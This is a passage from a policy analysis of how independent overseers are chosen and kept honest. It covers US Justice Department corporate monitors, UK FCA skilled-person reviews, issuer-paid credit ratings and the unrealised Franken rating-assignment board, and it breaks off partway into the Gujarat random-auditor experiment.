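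The company nominates candidates for monitor, and the Justice Department approves or rejects them. This makes it hard for a company to install an obviously friendly monitor. But a company that wants a lenient one can nominate five lenient candidates, and prosecutors may not be able to tell from an interview. If the company appears unwilling or unable to offer an acceptable candidate and the delay is doing harm, prosecutors can draw up their own list for the company to consider.

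### What changed in May 2025

Galeotti kept most of the existing procedure. His largest changes concern money and meetings, but he also relaxed some of the promises in Kenneth Polite's *Revised Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters* (2023), which Galeotti's memo replaced.

| | Morford, 2008 | Polite, 2023 | Galeotti, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | At least three, where practicable | Three | Three to five |
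| Company's promise not to hire the monitor | At least 1 year | At least 3 years | At least 2 years |
| Separate promise by the candidates not to work for the company afterwards | None | 3 years | Not among the listed certifications |
| Past work for the company | No set period | Candidates certify there was none, or disclose it for review | None in the past 2 years |
| Fees | No cap | No cap | Capped hourly rates and approved budgets |
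| Three-way meetings | No set schedule | No set schedule | At least twice a year |
| Target for choosing the monitor | None | 60 days | 60 business days |

The promise not to hire the monitor matters because, as Morford explained, a monitor who hopes to work for the company later may be less effective, particularly at disclosing new misconduct. A two-year ban only delays such work, so it might not remove this incentive for a law firm that expects to advise a company for decades.

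Whom the promise covers matters as much as how long it lasts. Polite's version covered the monitor's firm and everyone who helped with the work. Galeotti defines "monitor" to include the whole team, but his description of the company's promise does not mention the firm. If the promise covers only the team, the company could hire the firm's other partners as soon as the monitorship ends.

The promise may also be hard to enforce. A company that breaks a deferred prosecution agreement while it is in force risks prosecution. But the ban on hiring the monitor begins to matter when the monitorship ends, often around the time the agreement expires and prosecutors drop the charge. Breaking the promise then could embarrass the company, but prosecutors would have much less to threaten it with.

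The new fee rules require a cap on the monitor's hourly rate and a budget for the whole job. Before each phase, the monitor must submit an updated estimate for the division's approval. Morgan Lewis' *US Department of Justice Releases New Corporate Monitor Policy* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes this as the end of what some had called a "blank check" for monitors.

Companies have complained about the cost of monitors since at least 2009, when Eileen Larence described the issue to Congress in *Corporate Crime*, a report for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies. One company told GAO that 20 to 30 of its monitor's lawyers were billing it every day and that the team had attended a community service meeting, although the case was about securities fraud. In GAO's survey of 13 companies, total fees ranged from $8,000 to $2.1 million a month, and nine of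 the 13 still thought the total was reasonable.

Of eight companies that told GAO about problems with their monitors, three did not know they could raise them with the department, and three others knew but feared repercussions if they did. One company asked a US Attorney, the chief federal prosecutor for a district, to help with fees it considered unreasonably high. He declined to intervene, and the company signed the contract anyway to avoid starting on bad terms with its monitor.

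The three-way meetings let companies raise such problems regularly, and Galeotti describes them as a way to prevent "monitor overreach". They also give the company more influence over the scope of the work, because it receives the same estimates as the division and can argue that a planned visit or round of interviews is unnecessary. The company cannot cut the budget itself, but a division committed to reducing burdens on business may often agree with its objections.

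These terms apply only to the Criminal Division. The US Department of Justice (2023) has a separate policy for US Attorneys' offices, and the Antitrust Division follows *Selection of Monitors in Antitrust Division Criminal Cases* (Omeed Assefi, 2025). That policy calls for three candidates and a promise that typically lasts two years and expressly covers the monitor's firm. Candidates must also certify that they have no relationship with the outside lawyers who represented the company in the case. The Criminal Division's list of certifications doesn't include this one, even though those lawyers submit the candidates' names. A candidate who regularly gets work from them could truthfully sign every certification on the list, although prosecutors might still ask about the relationship in the interview.

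### Ashcroft and Zimmer

The modern rules date from a dispute over a monitor's ties to the prosecutor who gave him the job. In 2007, Christopher Christie, the US Attorney for New Jersey, settled an investigation into whether makers of artificial hips and knees had paid surgeons to use their products. The monitor for one of the companies, Zimmer, was John Ashcroft, who had been Attorney General and Christie's boss until 2005. The appointment could bring Ashcroft's consulting firm up to $52 million, according to *DOJ Issues Guidelines on Corporate Monitors* by POGO, a group that campaigns against government misconduct.

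The Justice Department had no rule on choosing monitors, so Christie did not break one. Individual prosecutors made these decisions without formal guidance, as Mondaq (2008) described. Zimmer was in a poor position to object because Christie, who was behind the appointment, could also revive the case against the company.

Critics objected that Christie, the prosecutor, had given his former boss, Ashcroft, a lucrative contract at the expense of the defendant, Zimmer. Ashcroft told Congress that he saw no conflict of interest. He had a point if a conflict means a tie to the company, because he owed the job to Christie rather than to Zimmer. The dispute was about his selection rather than the quality of his monitoring.

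WilmerHale (2008), a law firm, noted that the Justice Department issued its first guidance on the eve of the hearing where Ashcroft was to testify. Under the guidance, which Morford set out in a memorandum of 7 March 2008, no US Attorney can choose or veto a monitor alone. A committee that includes an ethics adviser must consider the candidates, and the Deputy Attorney General's office must approve the one selected. The guidance left the rest of the method open. For example, the company could pick a monitor subject to the government's veto, or the government could name three acceptable people and let the company choose.

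These rules would have made Ashcroft's appointment harder, but a committee could still have decided that a former Attorney General was the best candidate. Morford told prosecutors to refuse a monitor whose relationship with the company would make a reasonable person doubt the monitor's impartiality. He set no equivalent test for a monitor's relationship with the prosecutors and only reminded them to follow the general federal conflict-of-interest rules.

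Larence later reported GAO's finding that prosecutors had followed the guidance in all four appointments completed since March 2008 but had not fully documented two of them. In one case, the Deputy Attorney General's office gave its approval by telephone and kept no record. To answer GAO's questions, officials had to track down the people on the call, one of whom had left the department. The department introduced a checklist in August 2009.

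### Boeing's rejected plea deal

In the Boeing case, the department planned to take most of the choice of monitor away from the company. Two of Boeing's 737 Max jets crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In January 2021, Boeing accepted a deferred prosecution agreement on a charge of conspiring to defraud the regulator that approved the plane. The agreement did not require a monitor. In May 2024, prosecutors concluded that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud.

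In July 2024, Boeing agreed to plead guilty and accept a monitor during three years of probation. The government would select six candidates, Boeing could veto one, and the monitor would report to the Justice Department, not the court, according to ABC News' *US judge rejects Boeing's plea deal in a conspiracy case*. These terms gave Boeing far less influence than a company has under the Criminal Division's usual procedure.

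Relatives of the people killed still opposed the deal as too lenient, and in December 2024 Judge Reed O'Connor rejected it over its terms for the monitor. Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Plea Deal Over Fatal 737 Crashes Rejected by Judge* (2024) reports that he thought the deal would improperly require the parties to consider race in choosing a monitor and left him too small a role in making Boeing comply. Michigan Public (2024) quotes his view that "marginalizing the Court" in this way would undermine public confidence in Boeing's probation.

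The second objection applies well beyond Boeing. Prosecutors have a stake in the success of the settlements they negotiate, and these prosecutors' earlier settlement with Boeing, which had no monitor, had ended in a breach. A monitor who was chosen by them and reported only to them might be independent of Boeing and still hesitate to report that the new settlement was failing too, whereas a judge has less to lose from such a report.

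But judges have mostly stayed out of monitorships. When GAO asked about court involvement in deferred prosecution agreements, 12 judges who had handled them said they were generally not involved. The judges, prosecutors, companies and monitors GAO consulted cited more disadvantages than advantages in giving judges a larger role, including judges' limited time and doubts about whether it would be constitutional. They also said it could reduce the appearance of favouritism in choosing monitors.

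In May 2025, after O'Connor's ruling and under a new administration, the department replaced the plea deal with a non-prosecution agreement. Boeing agreed to pay or invest more than $1.1 billion and to hire a compliance consultant instead of a monitor. The department still needed O'Connor's permission to drop the existing charge. He disagreed that dropping the case served the public interest, but he granted permission in November 2025 because he concluded that he lacked the authority to refuse.

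One weakness of attaching an overseer to a negotiated settlement is that the parties can renegotiate and leave the overseer out, as happened with Boeing. In a memorandum issued the same month as the new Boeing agreement, Galeotti told prosecutors to consider whether consultants or auditors the company has voluntarily hired make a monitor unnecessary. This makes it easier to justify leaving out a monitor in other cases. A company can therefore sometimes avoid a government-approved monitor by hiring its own consultant or auditor without needing the government's approval.

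### How often prosecutors require monitors

Most settlements with prosecutors have not required a monitor. Larence counted 152 deferred and non-prosecution agreements made between 1993 and September 2009, of which 48 required one. The share fell from about 36% before Morford's guidance to 17% after it, although the later figure is based on only 35 agreements.

The number of monitorships has varied since then with the department's leadership. A former head of the unit that prosecutes foreign bribery oversaw 17 monitorships between 2010 and 2014, according to Compliance Week. In 2018, the department told prosecutors to require monitors only where there was a "demonstrable need" for them. The next administration dropped that presumption against monitors in 2021, but its return to them was brief. Winston Taylor's *Building Trust From Day One* (2026) counts one monitorship imposed by the Criminal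 Division's Fraud Section in 2021, five in 2022, none in 2023 or 2024, and one in 2025. The count leaves out other parts of the department, such as the money-laundering section, which required TD Bank to accept a monitor in 2024.

Under Galeotti's rules, prosecutors must consider the risk of another crime that would significantly affect US interests, whether a regulator already supervises the company, how good the company's compliance programme is, and whether the company can test that programme itself. A large company with an active regulator can make a strong argument on at least one of these points. The division began reviewing every existing monitorship in May 2025. Six months later, Compliance Week's *Assessing the impact of the DOJ's monitorship policy six months in* (2025) reported that the division had ended some early and left others in place.

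A monitor's term can therefore be cut short for reasons unrelated to the monitor's work. The company usually can't dismiss a monitor on its own. In GAO's survey, three of the 13 companies had contracts that prohibited dismissal, seven had contracts that didn't address it, and only one reported that it could end the contract, with the department's agreement. But a company can ask the department to end the monitorship, and the 2025 review showed that such a request can succeed.

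### Vetting and delay

Choosing a monitor usually took about two months from the signing or filing of the agreement, both before and after the 2008 guidance, but Larence found three much slower cases. One took 15 months, and in the other two the position was still unfilled after more than 17 months. The department blamed the delays on the difficulty of finding people with the right experience and resources but no conflict of interest with the company.

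Appointments were delayed again in 2022. Balfour Beatty Communities, which manages housing for military families, pleaded guilty to defrauding three branches of the US military, then waited nine months for the Justice Department to name its monitor. Bloomberg Law's *Corporate Monitorships Delayed as Justice Department Vets Picks* (2022) reported that three other companies were still waiting, including the bank NatWest Markets, which had also waited nine months. The department had rejected some of the companies' nominees, so those companies had to find and interview new ones. An official also blamed companies, saying that some argued against having a monitor until the last minute and only then began looking for one.

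A nine-month delay in appointing a monitor takes up a quarter of a three-year agreement. By then the company may have redesigned its compliance programme, leaving the monitor to assess decisions it could have helped to shape. The department can extend the monitorship beyond the original agreement to make up the time, but the company then stays under supervision longer than it expected because of a delay that may not have been its fault.

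Galeotti's target of 60 business days, about 12 weeks, is more realistic than the earlier 60 calendar days. His rules also add a fourth member to the committee and require prosecutors to assess each candidate's likely costs, so appointments may not become faster. But with fewer monitorships, officials should have fewer candidates to vet.

### Do monitors prevent further crime?

The official audits cover how the department appoints monitors much more than whether monitors work. At the end of 2009, the department had no measures of how well deferred and non-prosecution agreements helped to combat corporate crime, according to GAO's *Corporate Crime* (2009). GAO suggested tracking whether companies reoffended or carried out the reforms they had promised, and the department agreed to develop measures.

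Both would be hard to interpret. Prosecutors are supposed to assign monitors to companies with weak controls and a high risk of reoffending, and those companies might commit more crimes than others even with excellent monitors. A good monitor might also uncover offences that would otherwise stay hidden, which would make the company's record look worse. A fair test would compare similar companies with and without monitors, but such pairs are scarce because only a handful of new monitorships begin each year, in very different industries.

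Boeing broke an agreement that did not require a monitor, but nobody can know whether a monitor would have prevented the breach. A single case also cannot show how monitored companies usually behave.

Outsiders also have little to study, because settlements and court orders often keep monitors' reports confidential. Confidentiality makes a company more open with its monitor, since competitors and people suing the company cannot read the results. But it also means the public has to trust the department's judgement that a monitor it chose did the job well.

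### Discretion and the pool of former prosecutors

The main advantage of case-by-case promises is that they can cover ties a fixed list would miss. A candidate for monitor, for instance, must certify having no relationship with any of the company's employees, officers or directors. An old working friendship like the one behind EY's Sealed Air bid would be hard to reconcile with that certification, and an interviewer could ask about it directly.

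Case-by-case appointment can also make it easier to suit the monitor and the length of monitoring to the problem than a single rule for every company would. Morford noted that an accountant or engineer may be more suitable than a lawyer, and prosecutors can set the qualifications to match. The waste company Stericycle's 2022 agreement lasted three years but required a monitor for only two.

The same flexibility makes the safeguards easy to weaken. The memoranda are internal guidance and create no rights that a victim or shareholder could enforce in court. Prosecutors can depart from the selection procedure if the committee approves. The minimum ban on hiring the monitor has gone from one year to two, then three, then back to two, each time without a vote in Congress. The department publishes the names of some monitors but generally not its reasons for rejecting other candidates, so outsiders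 cannot easily tell whether it treats similar ties alike.

Larence also found that 23 of 42 monitors had worked for the department, eight of them in the same office that oversaw their case. They had left an average of 13 years before becoming monitors, but five had left within the previous three years. Former prosecutors know what the government expects, and five of the 13 companies GAO interviewed said they had looked for that experience. Five others worried that such a monitor might favour the department, although none could point to an instance with its own monitor.

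Monitors may also hope for more appointments. Bloomberg Law described the posts as highly coveted among partners at large law firms. A monitor who wants another one has to stay acceptable to both the defence lawyers who nominate candidates and the officials who approve them. The lawyers could avoid someone known for running up costs or finding too many problems, while the officials could reject someone known for missing problems. This is better than an auditor's dependence on one client, but it may favour people who avoid upsetting anyone.

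The available figures suggest that repeat appointments were rare, at least at first. Companies had hired 42 different monitors under 46 of the agreements GAO studied. Since there are so few new posts now, other work probably matters more than repeat appointments. Most monitors can return to defending companies against the same prosecutors, and some officials who choose monitors later do the same work. Sandra Moser, for example, ran the Fraud Section from 2017 to 2019, sat on the committee that selected monitors, and now defends companies at Morgan Lewis. This is an ordinary career and no sign of misconduct. But the two-year promise covers only the monitored company, so the monitor can still seek work from any other company that might need a defence lawyer.

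## Approved lists where the firm still chooses: UK skilled persons and US credit ratings

British financial regulation and the American bond market both have lists of approved overseers, but the firm being examined usually chooses from the list. In Britain, a regulator can refuse the firm's choice, much as the US Justice Department can refuse a company's candidate for monitor. In the US, a company selling bonds can hire any registered rating agency without anyone's approval. The Senate voted in 2010 to have a board assign agencies to one important class of bonds, but nobody ever set up the board.

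### How a section 166 review works

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how British banks, insurers and other financial firms behave. Under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, it can order a report on a firm from a "skilled person", an outside expert such as an accountant, lawyer, actuary or technology specialist. Of the 31 reports the FCA ordered in the year to March 2026, 12 concerned problems with financial crime, such as weak controls against money laundering.

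According to the FCA's *Skilled person reviews*, a firm can propose a reviewer, obtain the FCA's approval and sign the contract, or the FCA can hire the reviewer itself. Parliament added the FCA's power to hire reviewers directly in 2012.

The FCA keeps a panel of approved reviewers for the appointments it makes itself, partly to comply with public procurement law. A firm making its own appointment may pick from the panel or propose any other suitable reviewer, so the panel restricts the FCA more than the firm.

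| | The firm appoints | The FCA appoints |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the reviewer | Usually the firm, though the FCA can name someone or supply a shortlist | The FCA, after a tender where appropriate |
| Reviewer comes from the panel | Optional | Yes |
| Who sets the scope | The FCA | The FCA |
| Who pays | The firm | The firm |
| Who sees the report first | The firm, which can normally comment before the FCA gets it | The FCA |
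| Reviews in 2025/26 | 26 | 5 |

The firm pays under both routes but never controls the scope, so it has less control over the review than HireVue had when it commissioned its own audit. If the firm makes the appointment, however, it proposes the reviewer and sees the findings first. The FCA can talk to the reviewer during the work, and its rules require the firm to let the reviewer report certain matters to the FCA. These contacts make it harder for a firm to have a finding quietly softened, but their effect depends on the FCA asking the right questions.

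### The conflict checks

The FCA handbook's *SUP 5.4 Appointment and reporting process* lists what the regulator considers before it accepts a reviewer. Some factors concern competence, such as whether the reviewer has the right skills and can finish on time. The rest concern independence: whether the reviewer has a potential conflict of interest, for instance because the review might reflect badly on its own earlier work, and whether it has "enough detachment" to be objective, given how close its existing relationship with the firm is.

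The handbook gives three examples of when detachment matters. The reviewer may already have reported on the same subject, perhaps as the firm's auditor. The subject may be contentious enough to lead to disciplinary action against the firm or its managers. Or the reviewer may have helped build the system it would judge.

None of these ties automatically disqualifies a candidate. The FCA can approve the firm's own auditor if that would be cost-effective. An auditor that already knows the firm's systems will need less time, but it may also have to report that controls it accepted last year were inadequate. Under the handbook, specialised knowledge of the firm counts in a reviewer's favour, and reviewers usually acquire it by having worked for the firm. The FCA decides in each case whether that past work counts more for the candidate or against it.

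SUP 5.4 doesn't set a cooling-off period either. Unless the FCA or the contract forbids it, a consultancy could review a bank and bid for its advisory work a few months later. A section 166 review is usually a single job, so the hope of later work is probably a larger temptation than the hope of renewal.

### Who appoints in practice, and why

Firms make most of the appointments. The FCA appointed the reviewer in five of the 31 reviews it ordered in 2025/26, or 16%. The FCA's *Number of Skilled Persons Reports commissioned in 2025/26 Q1* (2025) records nine reviews, two of them with reviewers the FCA hired directly. The equivalent reports for later quarters show that it hired the reviewer in none of the six reviews in the second quarter and three of the 11 in the third, so all five appointments came in the first nine months.

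Firms made the appointment in all 13 reviews the FCA ordered in the first half of 2026, five between January and March and eight between April and June. The January to March figures are derived by subtraction, and the FCA may still revise the quarterly figures. Thirteen reviews are too few to prove a change of policy.

The FCA has said little about how it chooses between the routes, except that it picks the more appropriate one for each review. The FCA's *SUP 5.3 Policy on the use of skilled persons* lists reasons for ordering a review, including doubts about whether the firm would report on itself objectively. The only factor that bears directly on who appoints the reviewer is whether the FCA has the resources to do it and whether that would be the best use of them. Before deciding, the FCA normally discusses with the firm whom to appoint and who should make the appointment.

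The FCA can therefore order a review because it does not trust a firm to investigate itself, then let that firm propose the investigator. The FCA's veto reduces the risk that the firm will get a lenient reviewer. Only 11 reviewers carried out the 31 reviews, so a reviewer has to stay acceptable to the FCA as well as to its clients. But the FCA would discover a reviewer's leniency only if the problems surfaced later or someone repeated the work. A clearer policy would reserve direct appointment for cases where the firm's own managers may face discipline. The handbook already treats those cases as needing extra detachment, but it does not tie them to either method of appointment.

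When the FCA chooses the skilled person, the firm has to pay someone it did not pick. The law firm HSF Kramer complained in *UK further thoughts on skilled persons reports* (2013), its commentary on the new power, that the guidance gave firms little assurance that the regulator would control costs or quality when it made the appointment. The 19 reviews that finished in 2025/26 cost £47.6 million in total, an average of £2.5 million, although some of that spending fell in earlier years. The published figures don't show whether reviews are cheaper when the FCA chooses or when the firm does.

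### Who can see or challenge the report

A prominent parliamentary dispute over a section 166 report was about whether to publish it, not who had selected the reviewer. The report examined how Royal Bank of Scotland's Global Restructuring Group had treated struggling business customers. The FCA refused to publish it and planned to release a summary instead. Under the compromise described in Financial Institutions News' *FCA agrees to scrutiny of RBS report* (2017), Parliament's Treasury Committee would appoint a senior barrister to compare the summary with the full report and say whether the summary was accurate.

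That arrangement was a check on the regulator. When only the firm and the FCA receive a report, they can act on it, but customers cannot tell whether the reviewer missed something or the FCA left something out. If the FCA had appointed the reviewer directly, this would not have been solved, because the FCA would still have controlled publication.

Customers may also be unable to challenge the reviewer. Barclays agreed to compensate small businesses to which it had wrongly sold interest-rate products, and it appointed KPMG, with the regulator's approval, to check its offers. These customers had the most at stake in KPMG's independence but did not choose it. One of them, Holmcroft Properties, thought its offer was unfair and sought judicial review of KPMG's decision. In 2018, the Court of Appeal refused because KPMG was not performing the kind of public function that judges can review.

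The FCA has since applied the same model outside finance. Its *CTPS 13.4 Appointment and reporting process* covers "critical third parties", suppliers such as large cloud-computing companies whose failure could disrupt the financial system. A supplier that hires its own skilled person is responsible for judging whether that person is suitable.

### Credit ratings and who pays for them

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a bond, given as a grade from AAA, the safest, down through the speculative or "junk" grades. The issuer, the company or bank selling the bond, normally chooses and pays the agency. Here the issuer is the monitored party, and the agency is the overseer investors rely on.

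US regulators began recognising credit rating agencies in 1975 but did not define what an agency needed to qualify. The Congressional Research Service (2024) describes the approach as "we know it when we see it". Congress replaced it in 2006 with formal registration and supervision by the SEC. Ten agencies were registered in March 2024, but the three largest, S&P, Moody's and Fitch, collected 91% of the revenue.

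The conflict is sharpest in structured finance, where a bank pools many loans, such as mortgages, and sells slices of the pool with different levels of risk. A few banks arrange most of these deals, so losing one bank's business can cost an agency a lot of revenue. The bank can also redesign the slices until they get the rating it wants. SEC commissioner Kara Stein noted in *Statement by Commissioner Kara M. Stein on Credit Rating Agencies* (August 2014) that more than 90% of the AAA ratings on subprime mortgage securities issued in 2006 and 2007 later fell to junk. She blamed the agencies' short-term financial interests. The figure alone does not prove this, because an honest agency that failed to foresee the fall in house prices would have made many of the same mistakes.

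Better evidence comes from the early 1970s, when the two biggest agencies used different payment systems. Both originally charged investors. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, and S&P began charging corporate bond issuers in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of 797 corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While investors still paid S&P, it rated the same bonds lower than Moody's did. After S&P switched, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. The increase appeared only on bonds likely to bring higher fees and bonds of lower quality, where S&P had more reason to please the issuer.

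Moody's rated the same bonds, so the study can largely rule out that S&P's ratings rose simply because bonds had become safer. It cannot show which set of ratings was more accurate, since S&P may have been too harsh before the switch. It also cannot separate the effect of payment from the effect of selection, because an issuer that pays for a rating can also decide whether to buy one.

In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang (2012) examined 916 collateralized debt obligations, securities backed by pools of other debts, from the years before the financial crisis. A leading rating agency used a model to calculate how much of each deal deserved an AAA rating, but it often approved a larger share. Deals that did worst in the model tended to get the largest increases. Deals with larger increases later suffered worse downgrades, which is hard to explain if the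 analysts had spotted real strengths that the model missed.

The second study does not compare issuer-paid ratings with any other kind, so it cannot prove that fees caused the increases. Analysts might have sincerely convinced themselves of each increase, as the agents in the valuation experiments did. Even so, the two studies together make it likely that issuer payment raised some ratings, mainly where more money was at stake or analysts had more room for judgement.

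### The Franken amendment

In May 2010, Senator Al Franken proposed taking the first choice of rating agency away from issuers of structured finance. Senator Roger Wicker's *Amendment Ending Credit Rating Conflicts of Interests Passes Senate* (2010) reports that the Senate passed the proposal 64 to 35. Eleven Republicans voted for it, according to ProPublica's *Senate Vote 146*.

The amendment, whose text appears in the SEC's *Solicitation of Comment to Assist in Study on Assigned Credit Ratings* (2011), required the SEC to create a Credit Rating Agency Board. Most of the board's members would represent investors, and issuers, rating agencies and independent members would each have at least one seat. Registered agencies could apply to the board to rate particular kinds of structured product, and the board would admit those it found qualified.

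An issuer that wanted an initial rating would have to ask the board, which would select an agency. The board could use a lottery, a rotation or another method, but it could not consider which agency the issuer preferred. It would evaluate every agency at least once a year and give more work to those that performed well. An agency could refuse an assignment if it explained why in writing, and the board would then choose another agency.

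The issuer would still pay, but the fee had to be reasonable. The arrangement therefore changed how the rating agency was selected, not who paid it. In the opening section's invented example, the same change reduced the disadvantage of reporting honestly.

The amendment would have left two gaps. It covered only structured finance, so a bank could still have chosen who rated its ordinary bonds, and an agency assigned to rate its mortgage securities might have gone easy on them to win that work. An issuer could also have bought further ratings from agencies of its choice once it had the assigned one. It would have had to disclose which rating was assigned and which it had bought, so investors could have seen when the chosen agency was more generous.

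### What Congress passed, and why the board never appeared

Senator Christopher Dodd, who wrote the wider financial reform bill, thought the idea had merit but needed more study. When negotiators from the House and Senate combined their bills into the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010, they put section 939F in place of the immediate order to create a board.

That section, reproduced in the U.S. Code (2010), required the SEC to study the conflicts and the feasibility of assignment, then report to Congress within two years. After the report, the SEC "shall" make a rule creating a system that stops issuers from choosing the agency for the initial rating. The SEC must use Franken's version unless it decides that an alternative would serve investors and the public better. But the duty to make a rule applies only "as the Commission determines is necessary or appropriate". The Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's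 *Overhaul iffy for credit-rating agencies* (2013) reported that the law required only a study. Section 939F also called for a rule, although the qualifying words gave the SEC a way to avoid making one.

The SEC's staff finished the study, *Report to Congress on Assigned Credit Ratings*, in December 2012, about five months late. It carries a notice that the commissioners had expressed no view on its findings. According to a summary by the law firm Orrick, the staff considered three options: assigning agencies, changing an existing programme that encourages agencies to rate bonds without being hired, and finding other ways to pay them. They recommended a roundtable as the next step.

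The SEC held the roundtable in May 2013. About a week later, Marc Joffe (2013) declared the Franken plan dead in *Mr. Ratings Reformer Goes to Washington*. Joffe had spoken on one of the panels and previously worked at Moody's Analytics. He blamed the public consultation, in which most of the serious comments came from agencies and others who benefited from the existing system. He argued that regulators under political and budget pressure prefer small changes to existing rules. He thought twenty well-argued letters from supporters could have produced a very different result, which seems optimistic given how little political support the plan had left. Jaret Seiberg, an analyst at Guggenheim Partners, told the Democrat-Gazette that Washington had little appetite to "blow up the business model".

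In August 2014, the SEC voted three to two to adopt other rules on rating agencies' conflicts, internal controls and disclosures. *SEC Clamps Down on Credit Rating Agencies* (2014), a report by the consultancy FedFin, notes that Commissioner Luis Aguilar still wanted attention to the conflicts he saw as inevitable when issuers pay for ratings. Stein thought the rules met some, but not all, of the necessary goals. The SEC has never created the assignment board, and section 939F remains in the US Code.

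The alternatives discussed at the time also had problems. Investors could pay for ratings again, but non-subscribers would know less than subscribers, and subscribers can have conflicts too. For example, a fund that may buy only highly rated bonds might welcome a generous rating. The securitization industry preferred to encourage unsolicited opinions from agencies the issuer had not hired. Franken thought unsolicited opinions could coexist with his plan, but on their own they depend on agencies doing expensive work that the issuer has not paid for.

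### Objections to assigning overseers

Critics of the Franken plan raised objections that apply to almost any roster from which someone other than the firm makes the choice.

**Political control.** Tom Deutsch, who led an industry group called the American Securitization Forum, said the board would replace the agencies' independent judgement with a government mandate. The amendment's text does not quite support this, because the agency the board chose would still have decided the rating. But the board would also have judged how well each agency's methods worked when deciding how much business to give it. Franken went further, telling reporters he envisaged a board that would decide on rating methods. An agency that depended on such a board for work might adopt whatever method the board favoured.

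A lottery with published odds would leave the board little room to reward a favourite on any one deal. The board could still influence results by deciding which agencies to admit and how to set the odds. The amendment tried to limit this by banning gifts to board members and staff and by requiring them to stand aside from matters involving a prospective employer. These rules resemble the fixed bans on auditors' ties, but they apply to the people making the appointment. A roster moves some of the conflict from the overseer to the people who control the list, so they need safeguards as well.

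S&P argued that investors would see an assigned rating as government-approved and rely on it too heavily, according to International Business Times' *Senate Wall Street reform bill hits credit raters*. The amendment would have required every initial rating to carry a notice that no federal agency had evaluated or approved it. Investors might ignore such a notice, but SEC registration already gives rating agencies some official standing.

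An assigned agency might also object to paying for errors on a deal it had never sought. Its right to refuse the job largely removes that objection but gives issuers another way around the lottery. An issuer that drew a strict agency could be slow and uncooperative until the agency declined the job, then hope for a more lenient one in the next draw. The amendment provided for the SEC to publish agencies' reasons for refusing, which might expose an issuer that did this repeatedly.

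In 2011, eight agencies were registered to rate asset-backed securities, but their experience was unequal. The three largest had produced about 94% of the outstanding structured finance ratings. A lottery that gave all eight the same chance would have sent five-eighths of new deals to the other five, which had little or no record in the field. Arrangers who choose the agency themselves can use their knowledge to pick one with enough staff and experience, if they want one.

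The board could have handled much of this problem by admitting only competent agencies and giving larger ones more chances in the draw. Weighting the lottery by existing capacity would have kept nearly all the business with the big three and done little to help smaller agencies grow, but issuers could no longer have played the three against each other. Removing that power takes only two or three competent agencies, even if the market stays concentrated.

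S&P also argued that assignment would reduce competition and innovation and make agencies' opinions more alike. An agency that receives work by lot has less reason to improve. This objection assumes that agencies compete for issuers by being accurate, but the evidence suggests otherwise. In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), Becker and Milbourn found that as Fitch's market share grew, its older rivals S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings, and those ratings became worse at predicting defaults.

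In *Can Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies Improve the Information Quality of Issuer-Paid Rating Agencies?*, Xia (2014) found the opposite effect when investors paid the rival agency. After Egan-Jones, a small agency, began covering a company, S&P's ratings of that company followed its credit risk more closely. Egan-Jones chose which companies to cover, so something else about those companies may explain part of the improvement. The two findings are consistent if agencies compete to satisfy whoever pays them.

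Assignment could reward accuracy directly. In reply to the agencies, CEPR (2010), a Washington think tank, said that the SEC could easily keep a record of how accurate each one was. But it might take years to learn much from that record. Suppose AAA bonds should have a 0.1% chance of default over five years. A careful agency applies that standard, while a lenient one gives the grade to bonds with a 0.3% chance. If each agency rates 200 such bonds and defaults are independent, the careful agency has an 82% chance of seeing no defaults in five years, and the lenient agency still has a 55% chance.

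In reality, defaults cluster in crises, so quiet years are even less informative. The board could compare agencies with each other instead of waiting for defaults, and the amendment partly required this. But an agency judged against its rivals has a reason to copy them, which would produce the uniform opinions S&P warned about. Random assignment is easier to combine with rewards for accuracy when someone can soon repeat the measurement, as researchers did with factory pollution readings in Gujarat.

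## Environmental auditors in India: random assignment put to the test

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, hosted a rare direct test of random assignment. In 2009, the state's pollution regulator let four economists randomly assign auditors to about half the eligible factories in two cities, while the rest kept choosing their own. India's national government has since included random assignment in nationwide rules, along with a list of forbidden ties and a signed undertaking.

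### Gujarat's audits before the experiment

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board regulates about 20,000 industrial plants. Its inspections seemed to be failing to enforce the pollution limits, so in 1996 the state's High Court also required plants with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly audit. The dirtiest plants had to use an engineering college or similar institution. Plants in the next tier, which the experiment covered, hired and paid private audit firms. An audit team spent about a day at the plant in each of three seasons, measured the pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases, and reported to both the plant and the board.

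The court tried to limit the resulting conflict of interest. An audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and each of its teams could audit at most 15 plants a year. Team members needed relevant degrees, and the board had to recertify them every two years. A firm that filed an inaccurate report could lose its certificate, and its reports for other plants could become void.

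*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that before the experiment, regulators, auditors and plants all said the audits were unreliable. The board gave the reports little more than a formal review because it did not trust them. Industry then sued to have the audits abolished, arguing that the board ignored them, and lost.

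The price of an audit was another warning sign. Plants reported paying about INR 24,000 on average (roughly $480 at the time), and some people in the trade said a report could cost as little as INR 10,000. Duflo and colleagues used the board's sampling charges to estimate that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about INR 40,000. At the average price, an auditor who did all the work would have lost about INR 16,000.

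Some firms may have been able to do the work for less than the board charged, but a gap that wide suggests that many auditors were skipping measurements. If a plant and its auditor agree on the readings in advance, collecting samples only adds to the cost, and an auditor who skips it can offer the lowest price.

### What the researchers changed

The experiment included all 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that appeared to need an audit by a private firm. For 2009 and 2010, the researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system and left the other 240 in the old one.

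In the new system, the researchers randomly assigned plants to audit firms that had volunteered, giving more plants to firms with more certified teams. Each plant had to accept its assigned firm. The auditor received a flat fee of INR 45,000 from a central pool that the researchers had raised, so the plant could not negotiate or withhold it.

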